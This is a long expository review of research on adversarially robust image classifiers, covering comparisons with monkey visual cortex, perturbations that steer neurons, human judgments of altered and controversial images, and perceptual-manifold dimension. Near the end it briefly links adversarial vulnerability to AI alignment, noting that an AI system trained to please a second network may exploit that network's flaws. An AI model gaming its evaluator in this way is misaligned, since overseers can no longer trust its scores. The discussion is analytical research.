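Adversarial training made networks sort images in a common way, even across different architectures, but this differed from how the monkeys sorted them. Among standard networks, those with lower ImageNet accuracy matched the monkeys better (a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and match). Robust networks usually have lower accuracy, so that trend alone would have given them an advantage, which makes the result slightly worse for them than the averages suggest.

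This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that robust networks are more brain-like in general, but it doesn't contradict the control experiments, which test how responses change around particular images. The decision-variable study compares responses across many different pictures, where encoding models also showed no advantage for robust networks. The readouts also differ, because an encoding model can select any activations that resemble a neuron's responses, while the decision variable depends on the features that best separate the categories. A robust network could therefore contain good counterparts of IT neurons and still sort cars from planes differently. The decision-variable study is also limited because it used only 100 neurons from each of two monkeys, and it used every network's next-to-last layer, which may not be the layer most like IT.

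### Changing a monkey's neural activity through small image changes

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried to change the activity of chosen IT sites without changing their neighbors, using only small changes to what the monkey sees. They fitted a robust ResNet-50 to about ten sites using responses to at least 10,000 photographs, then ran PGD overnight on new photographs. The loss rewarded predicted change in the target direction and heavily penalized change in any other direction beyond a small allowance. For example, if the target is to raise site 1 alone and the responses of sites 1 and 2 rise by 3 and 1, the intended effect is 3 and the side effect is 1.

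The researchers measured effects in units of σ, the standard deviation of a site's responses to natural images, so 4σ covers nearly the whole normal range. One site that fired at 54–294 spikes per second for the original photographs averaged 514 for the altered ones, although the changes were hard to see. Across four experiments in three monkeys, with targets that combined several sites, the average intended effect was 2.7σ. This was 2.6 times the side effect for single images and 4.9 times when averaged over images, because the side effects differed in direction and partly canceled. Each photograph needed its own perturbation.

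The model ranked the targets fairly well by how easy they would be to reach, but consistently overestimated the size of the effect. Some of the overestimate probably comes from the fit rather than the network. When Gaziv and colleagues replaced the monkey with units from the same network in a simulation, the achieved precision was still five times lower than predicted, even with as many images as ImageNet contains. Their main experiments didn't include a standard network, so they show that a robust network is good enough for this kind of control, but not that it is necessary. The evidence that robust networks have an advantage over standard ones comes from the direct comparisons by Prince, Wang and Skrill.

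### Are neurons more robust than robust networks?

That nearly invisible changes can push a neuron beyond its normal range is surprising if primate vision is the standard of robustness. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, measured this sensitivity directly by attacking 21 IT sites in a macaque. For a site with response r(x), they defined sensitivity as

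s(ε) = E[ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of |r(x) − r(x + δ)| ] / σ

where σ is again the standard deviation of its responses to unaltered images. Dividing by σ makes it possible to compare spikes per second with the arbitrary units of a network.

Nobody can calculate the gradient of a real neuron, so Guo and colleagues attacked a model of it. They began with a robust ResNet-50 and a random readout. They showed the monkey the resulting images, retrained the model on its neural responses, and repeated these steps over six days. At ε = 1, the measured effect grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the last. Random noise of the same size had much less effect, which may be why earlier research had missed this sensitivity.

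The standard ResNet-50's units were about ten times as sensitive as the IT sites, while units in two robust networks were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. A perturbation of size 1 is smaller than changing one pixel from black to white. People asked whether two briefly shown images were identical detected a perturbation of this size 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. At about ε = 4, the average site responded as strongly to altered images from its least preferred category as to natural images from its favorite one. At ε = 10, firing averaged 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for favorite categories, although the altered images usually didn't look like the favorite category.

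The comparison is conservative. Guo and colleagues used an imperfect model to attack the neurons but exact gradients and 100 restarts to attack the networks, so a better attack could only make the neurons look more fragile. They also chose an estimate that errs on the low side when the recordings are noisy. However, the choice of layer may favor the networks. They compared IT with the next-to-last layer, which averages over positions in the image, but an earlier layer without that averaging matched IT best.

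The bigger problem is inferring how robust perception is from recordings at single sites. Suppose 100 neurons all respond to faces, and a perturbation of size 1 can move any one of them by 1σ, but each neuron needs a different, unrelated perturbation. The best perturbation of size 1 against their average then moves it by only 0.1σ. If the neurons respond similarly to natural faces, their average has nearly the same normal range as a single neuron, so it is about ten times as robust. Guo and colleagues suggest that the population, or a later brain area, may correct such errors. They also leave open that primate recognition is less robust than it seems, although they note that an earlier attempt to fool monkeys used perturbations of 21 to 43, which are easy to see.

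The individual units of robust networks are at least as stable as IT sites, but the robust ImageNet network in Engstrom and colleagues' experiments still lost more than a third of its accuracy under attack. Equal robustness in individual units evidently doesn't give equal robustness in the final answer. The measurements also complicate McNeal and Ratan Murty's proposal to use low sensitivity as a sign of a good brain model. IT neurons respond to changes people can't see, so an encoding model could be too stable as well as too fragile.

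Some commentators have extended the result from vision to human values. They argue that the cortex has much the same structure throughout, so concepts such as "good" are probably about as robust as visual concepts such as "dog". If adversarially trained networks already match the brain on "dog", they conclude, a machine could learn a concept of "good" at least as robust as a person's. But Guo and colleagues didn't establish that match, because they measured recording sites, not concepts. A picture of a dog that excites a site as strongly as the category that site responds to most still looks like a dog. The step from vision to ethics is also an assumption. Adversarial training needs correct labels and a definition of which changes should make no difference, and both are hard to supply for "good".

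The argument holds up better if it makes the more cautious claim that strong activity in a few units is poor evidence that what they normally respond to is present. The images that excited the IT sites most strongly didn't show what those sites normally prefer. Likewise, a system that arranged the world to maximize activity in someone's "virtue" neurons, if there are any, could produce something nobody else would call virtuous.

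## Do robust classifiers categorize images as people do?

Researchers have also asked people directly how they categorize images, because recordings from single sites can't show this. When researchers alter a photograph until a robust classifier categorizes it differently, people often do too. But when two robust classifiers put an image in different categories, people are about as likely to agree with one as with the other.

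### Altered photographs that change people's answers

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered ImageNet photographs using PGD on four versions of ResNet-50. One was a standard network, and the others were adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Online participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine categories, such as dog, frog or insect.

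The main results concern image changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 30. A change of length 30, spread evenly over the image, shifts each color value by about 20 of its 255 levels, so people can see it. That length is ten times the largest that Gaziv and colleagues call typical in research on attacks, but less than a quarter of the usual distance between two photographs, about 130. Random noise of length 30 hardly affects people's answers.

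When the changes came from the network trained at 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. Guessing among nine categories would miss the original 89% of the time, so this figure alone doesn't show whether people saw a different object or no object at all. In a more informative second test, each change was targeted at a particular new category, and people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Changes from the standard network didn't have this effect, and neither did blending in a real photograph of the target category up to the same distance.

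This is better evidence than the example pictures that Kaur, Santurkar and their colleagues published, because it measures what people recognize. The targeted changes also worked on photographs from other sources, with success rates of 51–55%. Showing the images for between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often people stopped recognizing the original category, so the effect doesn't depend on seeing the images only briefly.

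Gaziv and colleagues call these changes "wormholes" from one category to another, a term that suggests a hidden flaw in human vision. That may be too strong, because a dog photograph that has acquired a frog's eyes and skin does look partly like a frog. The match with people was also incomplete, since the changes had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as often as those of a second robust ResNet-50.

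### Attacks that change the correct answer

Standard robustness tests use much smaller changes and assume that the correct label stays the same. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) checked this assumption for their own network, which holds the CIFAR-10 record of 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. Under this attack, the network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts pictures, then classified these altered images.

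The three people were right about 64% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 44% of the time. If people would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters labeled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. The 727 images that met neither condition were considered invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed the labeled object. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network.

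In those cases, shifting each color value by at most 8 levels had made the picture look like an object of another class. The network was arguably right about the altered picture, but the benchmark counted its answer as an error. Attacks on robust networks can therefore change what people see even within the usual limit.

Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 percentage points.

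The human figures are rough, since they come from three raters who knew the purpose of the study. The raters also made mistakes on the unaltered versions of these small pictures, so the attack didn't cause all of their errors. The attack targeted the network, so the 90.46% figure doesn't measure how well people would withstand an attack on their own vision. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that this figure is close to the value of about 90% where they predict robust accuracy will stop improving with more computation. The match could be a coincidence, because attacking a different network would have produced different images for people to judge.

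### Controversial stimuli

These experiments show that robust networks and people share some features, but they don't show how often the two would disagree. As in the brain studies by Prince, Skrill and their colleagues, ordinary photographs rarely separate good models. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, therefore searched for images that make two models disagree. To find an image that model A calls a cat and model B calls a horse, they maximized the smallest of four numbers:

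min{ p_A(cat), 1 − p_A(horse), p_B(horse), 1 − p_B(cat) }

If A gives "cat" 0.9 and "horse" 0.05, while B gives "horse" 0.8 and "cat" 0.1, the score is 0.8. The search started from noise and followed the gradient of a smoothed version of this score. At least one of the models must be wrong about the resulting image, so people's answers always count against one of them. Unlike an adversarial attack, the method doesn't rely on small changes preserving the correct label.

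Sixty people rated how likely each of the ten CIFAR-10 categories was to be present in 420 controversial images and 60 photographs. A joint energy-based model, which learns to model images as well as labels, predicted these ratings best. Two adversarially trained networks came next, ahead of the standard ones. No model reached the noise ceiling.

When the search compared two standard networks, people usually couldn't recognize any object in the resulting image, and the same often happened with two robust networks. A classifier that confidently labels such an image clearly differs from people, but it was trained only to tell objects apart. The image therefore provides little evidence about whether the network places the boundary between cats and horses where people do.

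### Robust ImageNet classifiers that disagree

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, solved this problem by searching only among the outputs of the image generator BigGAN. They compared four robust ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L. Their robust accuracy at 4/255 ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%. For each image, the procedure was:

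1. Choose two of the classifiers and give each a different target class from a list of eight, such as lion, race car and container ship.
2. Describe a candidate image with 130 numbers, 128 for BigGAN's noise input and two for the mixture of the target classes.
3. Generate 22 candidates and score each by how much probability the two classifiers give their own targets.
4. Move the search toward the best candidates and repeat, for up to 500 rounds.

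The search uses no gradients, so gradient masking can't distort its results. Reznik and colleagues kept three images for every combination of classifiers and classes, or 1,008 in total. All contained object-like forms, though some were hard to identify. Each of 60 participants judged 168 images. For each image, they chose between the two target classes, with no time limit, and reported how certain they were.

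| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers with people, on images made to target it | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same classifiers with people, on images made to target the others | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust classifiers with people, on all images | 67.3% on average (60.7–73.2%) |
| One participant with another | 81.3% |
| One participant with the majority of the others, on the images targeting each classifier | 85.0–86.8% |

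On the images that targeted them, the four classifiers agreed with people no more often than chance. Unclear images don't explain this, because agreement was still only 45.3–54.5% when all ten people who saw an image gave the same answer. When a participant was certain, agreement was 48.0–52.6%, although the other participants' majority answers matched these responses about 93% of the time. A measure that took confidence into account showed a weak match with people for the two convolutional networks and no significant match for the transformers.

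The average score over all four classifiers had to be 50%, because the two targeted classifiers give opposite answers to every image and each response agrees with exactly one of them. But a single classifier that shared people's preferences could have scored about 86%, with the other three averaging about 38%. Reznik and colleagues confirmed this by simulating participants who followed one classifier's preferences and disagreed with each other about as much as real people do. That classifier scored 85.5–87.9%.

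So none of the four classifiers categorizes these images as people do. But the chance-level result doesn't show how often they differ from people on images in general, because four excellent classifiers that each made a few unusual mistakes would also average 50% on images chosen to expose those mistakes.

The 17 other classifiers are a better guide, because the search didn't target them. They agreed with people less than people agreed with one another, by 14 percentage points. They also agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, so they don't seem to share an alternative way of categorizing these images. (In the comparison with monkeys' visual cortex, robust networks did resemble one another. Choosing images on which robust classifiers disagree may have hidden such a resemblance here.)

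Among the 17 classifiers, the more robust ones didn't agree with people significantly more often, although a sample this small could miss a modest trend. All 21 classifiers had adversarial training, so the experiment doesn't show whether classifiers with standard training would have done better or worse. The results also cover only one threat model, ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255.

### The set of images a network accepts

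Controversial images reveal particular disagreements. Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure the overall mismatch by studying *every* image that a network confidently assigns to a class. They call this set the network's *perceptual manifold* for the class:

{ x : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

To sample it, they started from random static and followed the gradient of the class's log-probability until it passed 90%. They then calculated the samples' variance along each of their main directions and combined these variances λⱼ into a *participation ratio*:

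(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²

This ratio is an effective number of dimensions. Variances of 1, 1 and 0 give a ratio of 2. Variances of 10, 1 and 1 give 1.4, because nearly all the variation is in one direction.

| Images | Dimensions of pixel space | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 |
| Images accepted by a standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 |
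| Images accepted by the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 |
| Photographs of one kind of scene | 150,528 | about 20 |
| Images that CLIP matches to a caption of such a scene | 150,528 | over 135,000 |

Most of the accepted images look like static, even for robust networks. Recognizable animals appeared only in a few of the lowest-dimensional sets. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, for example, the sets for horse, dog and deer, with ratios of 140, 133 and 80, contained recognizable samples. A network with 43% robust accuracy had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, and none of its samples were recognizable. These results fit the metamer experiments, in which adversarial training helped people recognize a network's images but left a large gap.

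In the CLIP experiment, Salvatore and colleagues counted an image as a "bedroom" if its cosine similarity with the caption was at least 0.6. Ordinary photographs reach only about 0.3 with a simple caption, so this set would exclude most real photographs of bedrooms. A caption of random letters gave about the same dimension. The dimension therefore shows how easily static can drive CLIP's similarity beyond its normal range, but it is weak evidence about how CLIP represents bedrooms.

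### Whether high dimension causes fragility

Salvatore and colleagues think these high dimensions explain adversarial examples. If the set of "cat" images extends in nearly every direction, any photograph of a dog is probably close to it. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust, and the search had to move further from static to reach their sets.

This correlation could also arise because robustness lowers the dimension. A tiny change is enough to make a standard network classify static as a cat, so the samples remain almost pure static. A million images of pure static would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, practically the same as the standard network's. A robust network requires larger changes, which will lower the ratio if they have a common structure. Testing whether low dimension causes robustness would require reducing the dimension directly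 and seeing whether robustness improves. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to reduce the dimension.

Their simplified geometric model also leaves much of the remaining fragility unexplained. It represents the accepted set as a randomly placed ellipsoid with d dimensions. When d is small, the expected squared distance from a random image is about

(3,072 − d) / 6

This distance is 470 for d = 250 and 510 for d = 10. Reducing the dimension from 250 to that of real photographs would add only about 4% to the distance, yet networks at 250 still fail on more than a quarter of attacked images. The model may be too simple, but then it only weakly supports the claim that dimension causes fragility.

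Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch "exponential misalignment", because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They regard adversarial examples as a warm-up problem for aligning AI with human values. They argue that if researchers still can't make networks recognize objects reliably after more than a decade, it may be even harder to ensure good behavior across all possible images and texts.

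The two problems have something in common, since training covers only a tiny share of the inputs a system could receive. But the number of bad inputs is a poor measure of risk, because nearly all the images in these sets are static, which a classifier will rarely encounter unless someone searches for it. The comparison is more convincing when another system does the searching. An AI system trained to earn a high score from a second network may find inputs that the second network rates highly for no good reason. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, treats adversarial vulnerability as a direct problem for existing alignment proposals, not just an analogy. Measurements of image classifiers can't show how serious this problem is for values. Salvatore and colleagues expect language models to accept vast numbers of gibberish texts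 too, but they didn't measure this.

### Agreement near photographs and disagreement elsewhere

Robust networks can guide image changes that people recognize, yet they often classify images differently than people do. Reznik and colleagues argue that this happens because adversarial training constrains a classifier only near its training images, while the controversial images could be anywhere that BigGAN could reach. The training objective doesn't specify where the boundary between lions and race cars should lie in most of that space.

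This explanation is probably right but incomplete, because Gaziv and colleagues changed images by ten times the training budget and still influenced people. What a network learns near photographs evidently remains useful for images somewhat further from them.

The two kinds of search also optimize for different things. Suppose people judge an image by a visible feature c, and two robust networks have outputs c + a and c + b, where a and b are quirks of each network. The most efficient way to raise the first network's output by 2 is to raise c and a by 1 each, so people notice the change. But the most efficient way to raise the first output by 1 and lower the second by 1 is to raise a by 1 and lower b by 1. This leaves c unchanged, so people have no reason to agree with one network over the other.

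A third network with its own quirk would still do better than chance on these images because it also uses c. If c and the quirk are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the network agrees with people 75% of the time. This is somewhat higher than the real figures for untargeted classifiers, but it shows how partial agreement and chance results can occur together.

### Combining labels with a model of images

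If the trouble is that adversarial training leaves most of pixel space unconstrained, learning which images are likely might help. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* tests this idea with joint energy-based models, though without adversarial training. The researchers trained 11 versions of the same architecture to maximize

α · log p(x) + (1 − α) · log p(y | x)

after scaling the two terms to have similar influence. With α = 0, the network learns only to predict labels, and with α = 1 it learns only to model images.

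They compared the networks with people on six benchmarks, and the best value of α was always between the extremes. It was about 0.3 for matching the ClickMe maps of useful image regions, 0.8 for matching how people's answers vary on ambiguous CIFAR-10 images, and 0.5–0.6 for most of the others. Because the networks share an architecture, this comparison is fairer than earlier ones. For example, an earlier study of how glossy surfaces look to people had favored a generative model over a classifier with a different architecture. With the same architecture, the label-only network matched people's gloss judgments better than the image-only one, and a mixture matched them best.

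The consistent preference for a mixture is less striking than it sounds. Nine of the 11 values of α lie between the extremes, so six independent random choices would all land there about 30% of the time. The network with α = 1 also never learns labels, which puts it at a disadvantage in classification tests. The best value of α varied between tasks, so a network tuned for one kind of human judgment may be worse at another. The ImageNet versions worked on compressed codes from a separate pretrained network, because training on full images would have taken too much computation.

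None of the six benchmarks uses controversial stimuli, and the earlier evidence from such images is mixed. In tests by Golan and colleagues, a joint energy-based model had the best overall score on CIFAR-10, but its advantage over the adversarially trained networks came from the ordinary photographs. On the controversial images alone, there was no significant difference between the joint energy-based model and those networks.
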